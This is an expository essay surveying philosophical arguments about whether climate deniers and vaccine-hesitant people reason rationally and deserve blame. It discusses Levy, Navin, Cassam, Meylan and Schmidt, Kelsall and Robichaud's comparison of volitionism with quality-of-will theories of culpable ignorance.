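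Simpson and Handfield describe a follower of a doomsday cult whose clever, charismatic leader has predicted the date on which the world will end. When the date passes, the leader invents a reason why it will happen a year later. An apparently credible outsider tells the follower that he has joined a cult. The follower now has two authorities to choose between, so he can't settle the matter by deferring to authority. He may be unable to follow the leader's astronomy, but he can see that someone who makes up excuses like this is probably a liar or a fanatic. Simpson and Handfield think that people often make such judgements successfully and that it is irrational not to try.

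In *Being Rational about Radical Environmentalism*, Levy (2025) replies that he never recommended uncritical deference. People learn as they grow up, without special training, to consider automatically whether a speaker is competent or has a motive to mislead them, and whether the claim is plausible. Deniers do this too, but go wrong because they have what Levy calls "nonculpable" false beliefs about who is reliable.

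Levy also warns against a general rule of distrusting anyone who seems to be making excuses. Climate deniers accuse scientists of making excuses when they claim that scientists switched from "global warming" to "climate change" because of cold winters. He says that laypeople who think they have caught the experts out should usually assume that they are the ones who are mistaken.

This is good advice, but it counts against some of the people he wants to excuse. Dale only believed his friends, whereas a man who decides for himself that the change of name shows the whole science is a fraud has broken Levy's rule by trusting his own judgement over the experts'. Ed, the student who collected arguments from websites and pressed them on his classmates, is somewhere in between.

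Levy doesn't extend the excuse to every strange belief. He calls the evidence for QAnon, a conspiracy theory about satanic child abuse at the top of government, "laughably thin". In a 2020 poll, half of Americans said that it was true or that they weren't sure, but he thinks many of them didn't believe it and were trolling, supporting their side or having fun. This lets him maintain that believers are mostly rational, but someone who spreads a story he doesn't believe can't use the excuse that others misled him. If some climate deniers are doing the same, they don't have this excuse either.

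The philosopher Dan Williams objects that Levy would have to call white supremacism rational in a society whose authorities endorsed it, and call reformers such as Mary Wollstonecraft irrational. Wollstonecraft rejected the view, held by educated people in her day, that women were less intelligent than men. Levy accepts the point about white supremacism. He says oppression often produces misleading evidence for itself, since if you cram the poor into slums it will be easy to find signs that they are dirty. But he denies that Wollstonecraft was irrational. He argues that orthodox opinion rationally carried less weight for someone in her unusual position than for most women.

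Levy can reply to this objection that he is discussing whether beliefs fit a person's evidence, and that even someone who rationally believed other people inferior would have no good reason to be cruel to them. But this reply weakens the case for excusing deniers, since it implies a rational belief doesn't excuse everything a person does because of it. Dale could be rational in doubting the science and still be at fault for calling scientists liars.

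### Whether people could have chosen better sources

In *Bad Beliefs*, a reply that shares its main title with Levy's book, Gadsby argues that people have more control over their sources than Levy allows. They choose what to click on and whom to follow online, and they can often see what sort of community they have joined. The message board 4chan, where the Pizzagate conspiracy theory began, displayed a notice that only a fool would take anything posted there as fact. People may not be able to tell a fraud from an expert, but they can notice that a community values shocking claims over true ones.

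Levy answers that people change their sources only if they already believe something is wrong with those sources. Robichaud made a similar point about Joe, but Levy takes it further. He says it is close to the truth that beliefs happen to people. He agrees that this makes it hard to hold anyone responsible for their beliefs, and considers this "a benefit, not a cost" of his view.

This argument excuses too many people to help deniers in particular. If people aren't responsible because their earlier beliefs led them to look where they did, then Clifford's shipowner and whoever wrote the think tank's report aren't responsible either. The claim that deniers reason as well as everyone else helps them more, because it doesn't excuse the shipowner, who talked himself out of well-founded doubts.

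Gadsby disputes that claim too. He describes an experiment in which volunteers prepared either to defend or to prosecute Harris, an invented man accused of embezzlement. Those preparing to defend him came to think better of his character, and more of them thought him innocent, although taking a side had given them no new evidence. If joining a side is enough to shift people's beliefs, some of what Levy attributes to evidence may be due to loyalty.

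Levy has better answers to some of Gadsby's other examples. People are more likely to believe a statement they have heard before, which he considers reasonable because a claim they hear often usually comes from several sources. He distrusts some of the older experiments because their samples were small. He says only that the Harris experiment may show people rationally thinking well of someone they are about to defend, or that doing so may be neither rational nor irrational. This answer is weak because lawyers defend people they know to be guilty.

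### Credit for being right

If deniers are merely unlucky, people who accept climate science seem to be merely lucky. Murphy-Hollies and Caporuscio (2023) make this objection in *What is left of irrationality?*, using one of Levy's own examples. Some Indigenous American peoples cooked corn with wood ash, ground seashells or lime, which released the vitamin niacin and protected them from pellagra, a disease that affected people who ate corn elsewhere. They didn't know why the custom worked, but Levy thinks it was rational to follow it. Murphy-Hollies and Caporuscio point out that people elsewhere were following their own customs too. We want the first group to keep its custom and the others to question theirs, but neither can tell from its own perspective which group it is in.

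Levy accepts that being in the good position is good luck, and that people in the bad one would have an equally convincing story about why they were right. He applies this to himself too. Schliesser (2022) notes in a review of the book that Levy repeatedly admits that he accepts climate science on authority and will probably never understand much of it.

It follows that Ruth has little reason to feel superior to her brother, which seems fair if all she did was ask a colleague. But Murphy-Hollies and Caporuscio argue that people actively choose whom to trust, and that humble people choose better because they listen to people unlike them. They don't expect anyone to master the scientific literature. A person who hears a surprising claim can keep it in mind, notice whether other people mention it and ask someone who might know. If Ruth did this, she deserves some credit, and if Dale could easily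 have done it but didn't, he deserves some blame.

Levy doubts that such virtues vary much between people or explain much about who is right. But researchers have found that people who score high on a questionnaire about epistemic vices, such as closed-mindedness, are more likely to accept misinformation about Covid. Levy suspects that the questionnaire mostly identifies people who enjoy giving outrageous answers. That could be true of some high scorers, but it is only a suspicion, and the finding is some evidence that character matters.

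### Trusting scientists about everything else

Most deniers accept what experts tell them about most things. Simpson and Handfield paraphrase a similar question from the philosopher Alex Worsnip about people who believe that the Earth is only a few thousand years old. These people know that many outside their group disagree, so Levy has to explain why it is rational for them to give so much weight to people inside it. Simpson and Handfield compare them with the colonial explorers in Levy's book who ignored what indigenous people told them about food. The explorers constantly relied on other people's knowledge of navigation, but they wouldn't learn from outsiders and so missed knowledge that would have saved lives.

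Levy answers that competence isn't enough without goodwill. Dale may trust an engineer to design a bridge but distrust an equally clever climatologist because he thinks she is working for the other side. But if his only evidence of her ill will is that she believes in climate change, he is reasoning in a circle. Simpson and Handfield admit that sensible people do something similar. If a stranger told you that lizard people run the government, you would rightly stop trusting him about other things. Levy says he doesn't listen to climate deniers because he sees no reason to weaken a very well supported belief.

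The difference is that Levy can defend his confidence by pointing to independent evidence that climate scientists are reliable, while Dale would need independent evidence that they are not. Schliesser suggests Dale might look for it in the IPCC, whose member governments nominate the experts who prepare its reports. Anyone who has had bad experiences of government may therefore distrust the reports. Schliesser doesn't mean this as a reason to doubt climate science, and oil-exporting countries such as Saudi Arabia are also members, which makes a conspiracy to exaggerate global warming much less likely. Someone who doesn't know how the IPCC works might reasonably be suspicious of it, but someone who does needs a better reason.

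Murphy-Hollies and Caporuscio describe people who need no circular argument to reject the experts' view. They know who the recognised experts are and reject their view because it is the official one. They feel that the system has no place for them, so they can't accept its account. Levy's excuse fits these people badly, since they haven't mistaken a maverick for an authority. Their alienation may be a reason to blame them less, but it is a different excuse from Levy's.

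### Repairing the environment

Levy thinks that deniers' reasoning is mostly sound, so he doesn't expect much from teaching them to reason better. He wants to repair what he calls the epistemic environment, meaning the people, institutions and messages from which everyone learns. He calls misleading features of this environment epistemic pollution, and one of his proposals is to make it harder for people without expertise to look like experts.

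Levy argues that using such cues to change people's minds without giving them arguments isn't manipulation, because people treat the cues as recommendations and weigh them like any others. For example, being listed higher on a ballot helps a candidate only among voters who have no other basis for choosing.

Murphy-Hollies and Caporuscio think clearer labels could backfire, because a banner marking the experts' view would show alienated people what to reject. Simpson and Handfield add that somebody has to decide which authorities deserve the label, and can't do it by deferring to authority. Levy agrees that a community needs dissenters but wants them to dissent within their own narrow fields, which leaves it unclear who should judge between fields.

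Schliesser doubts that cleaning up will work while companies that profit from confusion keep their power, because they will find new ways to confuse people. He also thinks conflicting interests block action on climate change as much as false beliefs do. Someone who fears a carbon tax will lower his living standards may oppose it without denying climate change. Levy admits he has no great hopes for his own proposals and is "deeply pessimistic" about whether better ones would make much difference.

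## The case that distrust of vaccines can be reasonable

Levy's climate deniers go wrong because they trust unreliable people who seem competent and friendly to them. Some parents who refuse vaccines have a more direct reason to distrust the experts, because a doctor has treated them badly. Navin (2013), in *Competing Epistemic Spaces*, discusses parents who reject the medical consensus that childhood vaccines are safe and effective. He thinks they are mistaken and that many reason badly, but he objects to journalists who call them irrational or hysterical. He points out that mothers make most of the decisions about children's health care, and that calling women irrational is an old way of not listening to them.

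### Parents and their doctors

Navin thinks mothers have good reasons not to take a doctor's word on trust. Until recently, medical students in many countries commonly practised pelvic examinations on women under anaesthetic who had not agreed to them. The psychologist Bruno Bettelheim blamed autism on a poor early bond between mother and child. A mother who knows some of this history has good reason to ask more questions than her doctor would like.

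Many of the parents Navin quotes also describe bad experiences with doctors. Barbara Loe Fisher, who founded a leading American anti-vaccine group, thought doctors ignored what she told them about her child's decline after a whooping cough vaccine. Jenny McCarthy says her son's paediatrician mocked her for suspecting the MMR vaccine. Other parents say that doctors barked at them or talked down to them.

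The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term "testimonial injustice" for believing a speaker less than one should because of prejudice. Navin thinks some paediatricians do this to mothers, usually without realising it. Doctors have to judge whose reports to believe, and a doctor who ignores a reliable mother has shown that he judges badly. She therefore has a reason to doubt what he tells her about vaccines.

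A dismissive paediatrician gives a mother good reason to look for a better doctor, but his rudeness isn't a strong reason to distrust the MMR vaccine, because he didn't do the research on it. A mother can also know exactly when her son stopped talking without knowing why. Navin doesn't claim otherwise. He says parents are experts on their children's symptoms and histories and are right to demand answers, which is different from rejecting the medical consensus.

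Navin's evidence is also one-sided, since most of it comes from campaigners' accounts of their own lives. He replies that people usually know when someone has treated them with disrespect. That is probably true, but it doesn't show how many parents had equally rude doctors and vaccinated their children anyway.

### Doing without experts

Parents who give up on their doctors often turn to other parents. The message board of *Mothering* magazine had more than 300,000 posts about vaccination when Navin wrote. Anyone could join in and get a hearing, with or without a medical degree. Navin thinks mainstream medicine should copy this openness. But some of these parents won't accept that immunologists know more about immunology than they do, so they have no good way of finding out that they are wrong.

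For example, many campaigners were sure that thimerosal, a preservative containing mercury, caused autism. When studies showed this was very unlikely, they became just as sure that formaldehyde or aluminium was to blame. They were right to drop the first theory, but they never asked whether vaccines might have nothing to do with autism. Navin thinks they badly wanted to find a cause so that they could spare other children.

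Some parents also avoid anyone who might correct them. One user of the *Mothering* board told other parents that they were their children's real doctors and should find a physician who wouldn't argue with them about vaccines. Many campaigners stood by Andrew Wakefield even after the *Lancet* retracted his paper and the British regulator struck him off. McCarthy praised him for listening closely to parents. Doctors should listen to parents, but listening did not make Wakefield's results more reliable.

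Navin doesn't think the two sides are equally at fault. Paediatricians could treat parents with more respect without giving up any of their medical views, but the movement couldn't recognise medical expertise and still deny that vaccines are safe.

Even so, he thinks some of these parents deserve less blame because they have an excuse, though not a justification. Parents of a child with a serious disorder are often exhausted. Others have discussed vaccines for so many hours that they believe they have already considered both sides. A woman who senses that her doctor expects her not to understand the science may become too anxious or angry to follow his explanation, which then seems to prove him right.

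### A crisis of trust

In *Vaccine Hesitancy*, the philosopher Maya Goldenberg argues that people hesitate mainly because they mistrust the institutions behind vaccines, rather than because they misunderstand the science. She traces this mistrust to fraud, research scandals and misconduct, to drug companies' funding of vaccine studies, and to the discrimination that marginalised groups still face in health care. She adds that campaigners and social media have made the mistrust worse.

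Pielke's *Vaccine Hesitancy and the War on Science* summarises the choice Goldenberg offers between two diagnoses. If there is a war on science, denialists are exploiting an ignorant and biased public, and the remedy is to correct people's mistakes and fight the denialists. If there is a crisis of trust, public health agencies and experts have to change what they do. Goldenberg says hesitant people often believe that governments are not serving their interests, according to the University of Guelph's *Vox Consults U of G Vaccine Hesitancy Researcher* (2022).

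Confidence in governments' scientific agencies dropped dramatically in richer countries during the Covid pandemic, according to surveys cited in Schüklenk's *Transparency about Uncertainty and Vaccine Hesitancy* (2024). He discusses a suggestion by Giubilini and colleagues that the agencies were partly responsible because they refused to admit uncertainty. George Washington University's *Public Health Is Having a Crisis, Especially When It Comes to Vaccines* (2023) cites Harvard researchers who think the pandemic sped up a change in how Americans see public health, from a science to a field that each political party defines differently.

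A crisis of trust can explain why people refuse vaccines without showing that they are right to be mistrustful. If Americans lost trust along party lines, many of them may have reacted to politics rather than to anything the agencies did wrong. Misconduct in research doesn't always count against vaccines, either. Wakefield's paper, probably the most famous fraud in vaccine research, made a vaccine look dangerous.

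### Khay's reasons

To show that distrust can be reasonable, we have to look at the information a particular person has. Meylan and Schmidt do this with Khay, an invented lawyer who decides against the Covid vaccine in January 2021. She tells her friends that she is healthy and in her early forties, that she can't be sure the vaccine is harmless, and that she doubts it works well. She knows that serious scientists call it safe, but she says that scientists have often been wrong, and that other serious scientists said masks were useless at the start of the pandemic. She doesn't suspect a conspiracy, and we can assume that her children have had the MMR vaccine.

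Meylan and Schmidt based their hypothetical refuser on the reasons people most often give for refusing the vaccine, which concern their own circumstances, the vaccine's effectiveness and their lack of trust. They deliberately made her educated and comfortable, arguing that if someone with her advantages can rationally refuse the vaccine, so can people with fewer.

They hold her responsible for her belief because some evidence would change her mind. Another fifteen years of experience with the vaccine would probably be enough, since she already accepts older vaccines.

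Meylan and Schmidt then test whether the belief is rational. The first test is coherence, which requires that a person's beliefs don't contradict each other and that they match what she thinks the evidence shows. Khay seems to pass, because she thinks there is enough evidence against the vaccine's safety. A critic might reply that an educated woman surely knows that experts judge vaccines better than she does, and that she takes other medicines on their word. Meylan and Schmidt answer that everybody has contradictions they haven't noticed. You may know that your friend Tom dislikes cumin but forget it while you cook a meal full of it, thinking everyone will enjoy it, and this makes you forgetful but not irrational. If Khay did notice her contradiction, she could remove it by trusting scientists less.

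This test is too easy to pass. A member of a doomsday cult could pass it if he distrusted everyone outside the cult. And Khay isn't much like the forgetful cook, since she brings up the reliability of scientists herself when explaining her decision.

The second, harder test is whether the belief fits the reasons a person actually has. Someone who doesn't know that the house is on fire isn't irrational to stay inside. Similarly, expert testimony may carry little weight for someone who has good grounds to distrust the experts, so the result depends on whether Khay has such grounds.

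Meylan and Schmidt offer two reasons for distrust. One is mistreatment, such as sexism, racism and contempt for patients' concerns, and Khay has probably experienced or heard about some of it. The other is what Levy calls epistemic pollution. One example is a right-wing American group whose name makes it sound as if it speaks for the country's paediatricians. Levy also includes faults in science itself, such as results that other researchers can't reproduce and studies that depend on company money. Khay has also read conflicting news reports and knows that scientists disagree about new variants.

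These are good reasons to be cautious about a new vaccine, but not for Khay to trust her own judgement over the scientists'. She is fairly confident that the vaccine is more dangerous than the virus to a healthy woman of her age. But she presumably learned how the virus affects people of her age from the same scientists, or from news reports about their work. If their mistake about masks is a reason to doubt the vaccine, it is also a reason to doubt that the virus poses little danger to her.

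Khay's privilege causes another problem. Meylan and Schmidt made her privileged so that their conclusion would extend to everyone else, but their best grounds for distrust, racism and disrespect, apply least to someone like her. People who have suffered racism or disrespect have a stronger case for distrust, and it doesn't depend on Khay's.

It is also unclear how many refusers resemble Khay. Reviewers of the paper disagreed about this, and Meylan and Schmidt say they could settle for the weaker claim that a large subgroup of refusers has rational distrust. Surveys show that each of Khay's reasons is common among refusers, but not that many refusers have only those reasons. Meylan and Schmidt's own description of many refusers doesn't sound much like Khay. To show that refusers aren't simply leaving vaccination to other people, they say that many spread anti-vaccination material and feel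 a duty to warn others.

### Answerable but not to blame

Meylan and Schmidt hold Khay responsible for her belief but say that she has done nothing to deserve criticism for it. These judgments are compatible. A surgeon whose patient dies is responsible for the decision to operate, but nobody should blame her if she had good reasons for it. Unlike a man who thinks he lives in the age of knights, Khay can answer for her belief, and Meylan and Schmidt think her answer is good enough. In their summary of the paper, they say that refusers often seem blameless because their refusal rests on a rational belief.

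Meylan and Schmidt compare Khay's situation to one in which your friend lies about being a good snowboarder, you believe her and take her to a steep slope, and she breaks her wrist. You had a reason to keep her on the easy slopes, but you couldn't have recognised it. Khay may likewise have heard that the vaccine keeps hospitals from filling up but be unable to see this as a sufficient reason to have it, because she distrusts the people who say so. But she has heard the truth many times and dismissed it, whereas nobody told you that your friend was a beginner. Meylan and Schmidt accept that the comparison therefore works only if Khay was right to be so distrustful.

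They also think the excuse weakens as more people get the vaccine without coming to harm, and that someone who never reconsiders may end up at fault. People who refused a Covid vaccine in January 2021 could truthfully say it was new, but parents who refuse MMR today can't, because researchers have followed millions of vaccinated children.

### Accusing people of thinking badly

Critics often attribute vaccine refusal to an epistemic vice, a trait such as gullibility or dogmatism that gets in the way of knowledge. In *Misunderstanding vaccine hesitancy*, the philosopher Quassim Cassam argues that making this accusation can also be a vice. Suppose a woman puts a man's belief that MMR causes autism down to gullibility. She may not have asked for his reasons. She has assumed that one flaw explains everything, and she probably understands him less well than she thinks. She may also enjoy feeling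 cleverer than he is. Cassam accepts that such accusations are sometimes correct. He admits that he has made them himself, and in his book on epistemic vices he blames those vices for some of the bad planning before the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

He doubts that they are correct about most hesitant parents, and he relies on studies of how parents decide by Jennifer Reich and by Melissa Leach and James Fairhead. In the United States, parents who choose not to vaccinate tend to be white, married, educated and well off. They follow modern parenting advice to treat every child as unique and to look into things for themselves. The parents in Reich's study who declined MMR accepted the tetanus vaccine because they thought tetanus was a more serious danger.

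Cassam argues that parents who distrust vaccines aren't gullible, since a gullible person trusts too easily and they distrust doctors, drug companies and officials. He also argues that they aren't dogmatic, because many had no opinion about vaccines before they had children, and they spent a lot of time on the official advice, if only to justify rejecting it. Calling them gullible implies that they passively absorb propaganda, when they are making up their own minds. Cassam considers this an epistemic injustice, because it wrongs them as thinkers. The label is also applied selectively, since plenty of parents follow the official advice without thinking about it and nobody calls them gullible.

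Cassam is right that the accusation of gullibility is selective. Ruth, who accepted climate science because a colleague told her about it, would never face it. But his defence against the charge of dogmatism is weak, because someone who reads the official advice only to rebut it may be as dogmatic as someone who never reads it. People can also be gullible about some sources and not others, as when a man who suspects every bank hands his savings to a charming friend. Cassam would call this bad judgement rather than gullibility, but on that description the parents who believed Wakefield still judged badly.

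Cassam also grants that parents can overrate their own expertise and that this is a vice. He accepts that thinking for oneself can be disastrous without the necessary background knowledge. He and Navin therefore disagree less than they seem to. Navin found more vices partly because he looked at campaigners and message boards, while Cassam drew on studies of ordinary parents. Neither shows that character plays no part, and the questionnaire results that Levy tried to explain away suggest that it plays some.

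### People who think they are exceptions

Cassam says it isn't obvious that hesitant parents are wrong about whether vaccines are safe for their own children. He quotes Goldenberg's remark that vaccines are safe enough for public health purposes but that "parents want to know if vaccines are safe for *their* kids". Studies of whole populations, he says, can't answer that question.

But a general figure is still the best estimate for a particular child unless something sets that child apart. If a vaccine harms one child in a million and a mother knows of nothing unusual about her son, she should think his risk is about one in a million. That figure already includes the chance that a child has a hidden weakness.

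Some people know something about themselves that bears on whether they should be vaccinated, which Kelsall (2023), in *The Rationality of COVID-19 Vaccine Hesitancy*, calls "exception information". He separates distrust, which means judging that an expert is dishonest, incompetent or wrong, from mistrust, which means being unsure. A person with an allergy to an ingredient can rationally distrust a recommendation to have the vaccine. Most exception information is less conclusive. A pregnant woman may worry because nobody has tested the vaccine on women like her, or because a friend miscarried after having it. Kelsall thinks it would be irrational for her to ignore this and equally irrational to conclude that the vaccine is dangerous. In his view, she should mistrust the recommendation and ask a doctor.

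Kelsall argues that she can't settle the question alone, because people's experience of their own symptoms is a poor guide to the cause. Some people develop symptoms because they expect a vaccine to make them ill, and these feel the same as symptoms the vaccine causes. A virologist can find out what a vaccine contains and how the body responds to it. Kelsall recommends consulting an ordinary local doctor, and doesn't expect anyone to become a virologist or check researchers' credentials. Many people, including many from marginalised groups, trust local doctors more than they trust governments.

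The doctor has duties too. If he dismisses the woman's question, her mistrust remains reasonable. If he tells her about trials in pregnant women, she ought to accept his answer, and if there haven't been any such trials, he should say so.

Khay has exception information, because she is healthy and fairly young. But in Meylan and Schmidt's story she talks to her husband and friends, not to a doctor. On Kelsall's view she was right to hesitate but should then have asked a doctor. This criticism is more precise than calling her irrational, and a single appointment would have answered it. It doesn't apply to the mothers in Navin's article, who asked a doctor and were mocked. They could have tried another doctor, but it is harder to blame them for not doing so.

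### From the institution to the vaccine

Terzian and Corbalán (2021) argue in *Our Epistemic Duties in Scenarios of Vaccine Mistrust* that we normally have a duty to object when someone voices doubts like these, because false claims about vaccines spread and make it harder for others to know whom to trust. On their view, if your friend says at a picnic that the Covid vaccine came out too quickly to be safe, you should disagree.

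They make an exception for some people whose mistrust comes from mistreatment. One of their examples is a Black American emergency doctor who was entitled to an early Covid vaccine but planned to wait, because she didn't trust one developed under President Trump. Another is a Black American who refuses the flu vaccine because of how doctors once treated African Americans, and fears learning years later what was in it. The best-known case of such treatment is the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades to observe the disease. Many Black patients also have more recent reasons for mistrust. They say that doctors misdiagnose them or don't believe they are in pain.

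If a white friend who has always trusted doctors tells her that the medical system is trustworthy, he is contradicting her about something she knows better than he does. Terzian and Corbalán think it may also be unjust for him to accept her distrust of the system but dispute her distrust of this vaccine, because the second follows rationally from the first and he would be treating her as less than rational.

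The claim about the vaccine is doubtful. People can question a conclusion without insulting whoever drew it, and if a friend has suffered injustice, it would be rather condescending to keep quiet for that reason about a vaccine that might save her life. She may also be entirely reasonable to distrust the system without distrusting every medical finding. The Tuskegee study shows that American health officials were willing to deceive Black patients, but not that researchers in other countries are wrong about a vaccine they recommend to their own populations. Those researchers had no part in the study and would gain nothing by protecting the officials. The men at Tuskegee also suffered because officials withheld a treatment, so their case is an odd reason to refuse a vaccine.

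How far distrust should extend therefore depends on how much independent evidence there is. For the MMR vaccine there is a great deal, from different countries and kinds of study. There was much less for the Covid vaccines in early 2021, when a person who distrusted the companies and regulators had few other places to look. Someone who knows about the independent evidence and still rejects it needs a further reason, but a person who has never heard of it because she stopped going to doctors who treated her badly has a better excuse.

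Terzian and Corbalán think a family doctor who has earned her trust should accept that she knows why she mistrusts the system, and then argue with her about the vaccine. They quote an African American physician whose patient had gone without routine care because he couldn't find a doctor who looked like him and understood his culture. When she went on maternity leave, he refused to see her colleagues. If trust is this personal, a national advertising campaign probably won't reach him, but his own doctor might.

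### Danger to other people

Even when it is reasonable to doubt a vaccine, it could still be wrong to refuse it, because refusal can endanger others. OUPblog's *Which anti-vaxxers are irrational?* compares two invented refusers. Alanna has seen good evidence that the Covid vaccine is safe but believes it is dangerous. Brent knows it is safe, but he is young and healthy, doesn't much care about protecting other people and can't be bothered to get it. The post argues that it is a mistake to call Alanna irrational but not Brent. Whether or not Brent is irrational, his refusal is wrong even though all his beliefs about the vaccine are true.

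Khay cares more than Brent does, but she too has someone to protect. Her elderly mother often visits, which is one reason Khay and her husband discussed the vaccine so much. Yet when she explains her decision to her friends, she mentions only her own health. Her belief that she should not have the vaccine depends both on what she thinks about side effects and on how much weight she gives to her mother's safety, and a person can give this too little weight while reasoning well about the science.

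Meylan and Schmidt reply that she may not be able to see the danger to others as a sufficient reason to get vaccinated, partly because she distrusts the medical establishment and partly because modern health care encourages patients to think like customers. Distrust might explain why she doubts that the vaccine would protect her mother. Thinking like a customer is a poor excuse, because someone who thinks only of what she gets out of health care is making the mistake the critic complains about.

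Cassam's defence of hesitant parents has the same gap. He says that ignoring the effect on other children is an ethical flaw, not an epistemic one, so he clears these parents of thinking badly but not of acting badly. The flaw is serious with measles, because an unvaccinated child can infect others who are too young or too ill to have the MMR vaccine. A parent who sincerely believes that the vaccine would harm her child isn't selfish in the way Brent is, but she is still relying on other parents to accept what she thinks is a danger to their children. If she doesn't mind that, her sincerity is little excuse, and if she tries to warn them, as many refusers do, more children will go unvaccinated.

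Meylan and Schmidt conclude that making vaccination compulsory is illegitimate at first sight, because it forces rational people to act against their own judgement. They contrast Khay with a man who thinks the evidence favours the vaccine but still believes he shouldn't have it. Pushing that man towards vaccination might help him follow his own view of the evidence. Pushing Khay would be more like what politicians do when they buy people's data to target undecided voters with advertisements. A reviewer asked whether their argument would also protect a sexist whose beliefs happened to be rational. Meylan and Schmidt answered that the state may sometimes override a rational belief but always has a strong reason not to. Severe harm can outweigh that reason, and a mandate may then be permissible or even obligatory.

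This conclusion is weaker than it first appears, since governments usually propose mandates because they expect severe harm. A government can also penalise refusal because it endangers other people, without claiming that those who refuse are irrational or wicked. Similarly, Kauppinen's driver, whose friend had assured him that the drinks were weak, did nothing to deserve resentment, but he still had to pay the fine. Khay's rationality is a good reason to try persuading her first, ideally through a doctor she trusts, but it doesn't give her a right to expose her mother's neighbours to the virus.

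## When not knowing is an excuse

A mother who declines MMR because everyone she trusts has warned her against it doesn't know that the vaccine is safe. Most philosophers think ignorance excuses a person unless it is culpable, meaning her own fault, but they disagree about what makes it her fault. Robichaud compares the two main theories by applying them to three men building houses.

### Three builders

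Both men could pay extra for energy-efficient technology, but they choose the cheaper option without knowing that climate change is a serious threat. Strat has heard enough to know that it might be worth looking into. His neighbour is a respected climate scientist, but he doesn't ask her about it because she might tell him to spend the money.

Tex follows climate change avidly, but only through the very conservative news sources his family has used for generations. He thinks climate scientists are brainwashed leftists who want to spread socialism. He could find out the truth only with great difficulty. Norm could find it out easily, since he has nothing against scientists, but it never occurs to him that there is anything to look into.

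Robichaud assumes that all three men ought to have built greener houses. Some philosophers deny this because one household's emissions make so little difference. Robichaud cites David Frame's calculation that a person from a wealthy country emits more than 800 tons of carbon dioxide in a lifetime, which warms the planet by about half a billionth of a degree and shortens people's lives by a combined several months. If that is roughly right, the builders do some harm, and the question is whether their ignorance excuses them.

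### Tracing ignorance back

Volitionism is the view that ignorance is culpable only if it traces back to a moment when the person knowingly failed to do what they should have done to find out. Its main defenders are Michael Zimmerman, Gideon Rosen and Levy. They accept that people have duties to inform themselves. For example, we should check the expiry date on a medicine before giving it to someone, because we might otherwise hurt them. Likewise, a man about to build a house ought to find out how much his choices will affect the climate.

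If Norm had thought "I really should read up on this" and watched television instead, volitionists would blame him for his ignorance and for the house. But he never had that thought, so he didn't know he was neglecting a duty. Perhaps he should have known, because everyone ought to ask at some point what the most serious moral problems of their time are, and anyone who asks will soon hear about climate change. But Norm never asked, and it never struck him that he should. A critic can keep going back to earlier failures, but at each one we have to ask again whether Norm knew he was failing. Volitionists say he is to blame only if at some point he knew he ought to find something out and chose not to.

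They excuse Tex because, like Fouke's Joe, he sees nothing left to investigate. If he ever thought he ought to re-examine his reasons and decided not to, he would be to blame from then on.

Volitionists can blame Strat only if he believed he had a duty to ask his neighbour. He might merely have thought it sensible to ask her, just as someone can have good reasons to learn French without thinking it a duty. In that case a strict volitionist has to excuse him too.

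Since this seems too lenient, some philosophers have loosened the requirement for blame. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), Alexander Guerrero argues that a person who admits that an act might well be wrong can be to blame for doing it. In an earlier paper, Robichaud argued that it is enough for the person to see sufficient reasons against the act, even if he doesn't think they are decisive. Strat is probably to blame under both proposals, because he had a fair idea of what his neighbour would say. Neither proposal affects Tex or Norm, who had no doubts.

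Volitionists defend their view mainly by appealing to fairness. Rosen thinks it is unfair to blame someone for an act if they blamelessly believe there is no compelling moral reason against it. Levy adds that we can reasonably expect people to do only what they could decide to do by reasoning from what they already believe. Nothing Tex believes would lead him to consult a climate scientist, so he would learn the truth only by accident. On this view, Tex has an excuse but not a justification, so volitionists can still say he should have built a greener house. Rosen calls that distinction crucial in *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance* (1999).

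### What ignorance shows about a person

According to the quality-of-will view, ignorance is culpable if it expresses too little concern for what matters morally, even if the person didn't know he was neglecting anything. Robichaud uses the philosopher Nomy Arpaly's version, which holds that people show good will by responding to moral reasons.

Arpaly imagines a man called Solomon, who grew up in a community that sheltered him from many facts about women. He believes women are less intellectually capable than men. While he lives there, his belief may show only that he has seen little evidence against it. But if he moves away, meets women every day who are plainly as capable as men, and still doesn't change his mind, Arpaly thinks he lacks good will, because he doesn't care enough about getting the facts right.

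Quality-of-will theorists also discuss an ancient slaveholder who beats a slave and sees nothing wrong with it. Many blame him, however he formed that view, because he knows he is hurting someone and doesn't care. Tex, by contrast, doesn't know that his house will hurt anyone. Most quality-of-will theorists agree that an act shows contempt for other people only if the person knows the relevant facts about what he is doing. To blame Tex, they have to show that he is ignorant of those facts because he doesn't care enough, as Arpaly does with Solomon.

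They have no such trouble with Strat. Robichaud calls it reckless that he would rather risk adding to a very serious problem than learn something that would make it harder to choose the cheaper house.

Their judgement of Tex depends on why he distrusts scientists. Robichaud imagines that Tex has no time for people with fancy degrees, takes their warnings as messages from self-important "readers" and won't reconsider. This Tex is to blame. He could follow better sources, since he already follows plenty of bad ones. It would be much harder to blame a Tex who trusted his family and had no ill will toward scientists.

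Norm's case also depends on details, so Robichaud describes several versions of him. Ineffectual-Norm thinks big problems are for powerful people to sort out. He doesn't vote, and he concentrates on things he can affect, such as his budget. His attitude might be honest modesty, which shows no lack of good will, or it might have turned into complacency or stubbornness, which would show a lack of it. Dense-Norm never thinks about the wider effects of anything he does. If nobody he knows mentions climate change and he never reads about it, even a caring person in his position might be just as ignorant. But if he is so self-centred that he would ignore a clear warning, his ignorance is culpable.

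| Builder | Volitionism | Quality-of-will view |
|---|---|---|
| Strat, if he believes he ought to ask | To blame | To blame |
| Strat, if he only thinks asking would be sensible | Not to blame | To blame |
| Tex, if he has closed his mind out of contempt | Not to blame | To blame, though perhaps less because the truth is hard for him to find |
| Ineffectual-Norm, if he is honestly modest | Not to blame | Not to blame |
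| Ineffectual-Norm, if he is complacent or stubborn | Not to blame | To blame |
| Dense-Norm, if he never hears about climate change | Not to blame | Not to blame |
| Dense-Norm, if he is self-centred | Not to blame | To blame |

Robichaud doesn't choose between the theories, but he suggests that we should be less confident in our judgements where the theories disagree. He thinks people are often right to blame others for being ignorant about the climate but may be wrong just as often, so they should learn the details before they accuse anyone.

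Only Tex is a climate denier, because Strat and Norm have no view about the climate. Both theories therefore imply that people who knowingly avoid the subject are blameworthy, but they differ on whether someone who has followed it for years and rejects the science is too.

### How hard it is to find out

Robichaud thought Tex's surroundings might reduce his blame without removing it. In *Climate Change, Difficulty, and Ignorance*, Robichaud (2023) argues that judgements of ignorant people become much subtler if we consider how hard it was for them to get things right and what kind of difficulty they faced. He thinks several of the rival theories can take this into account.

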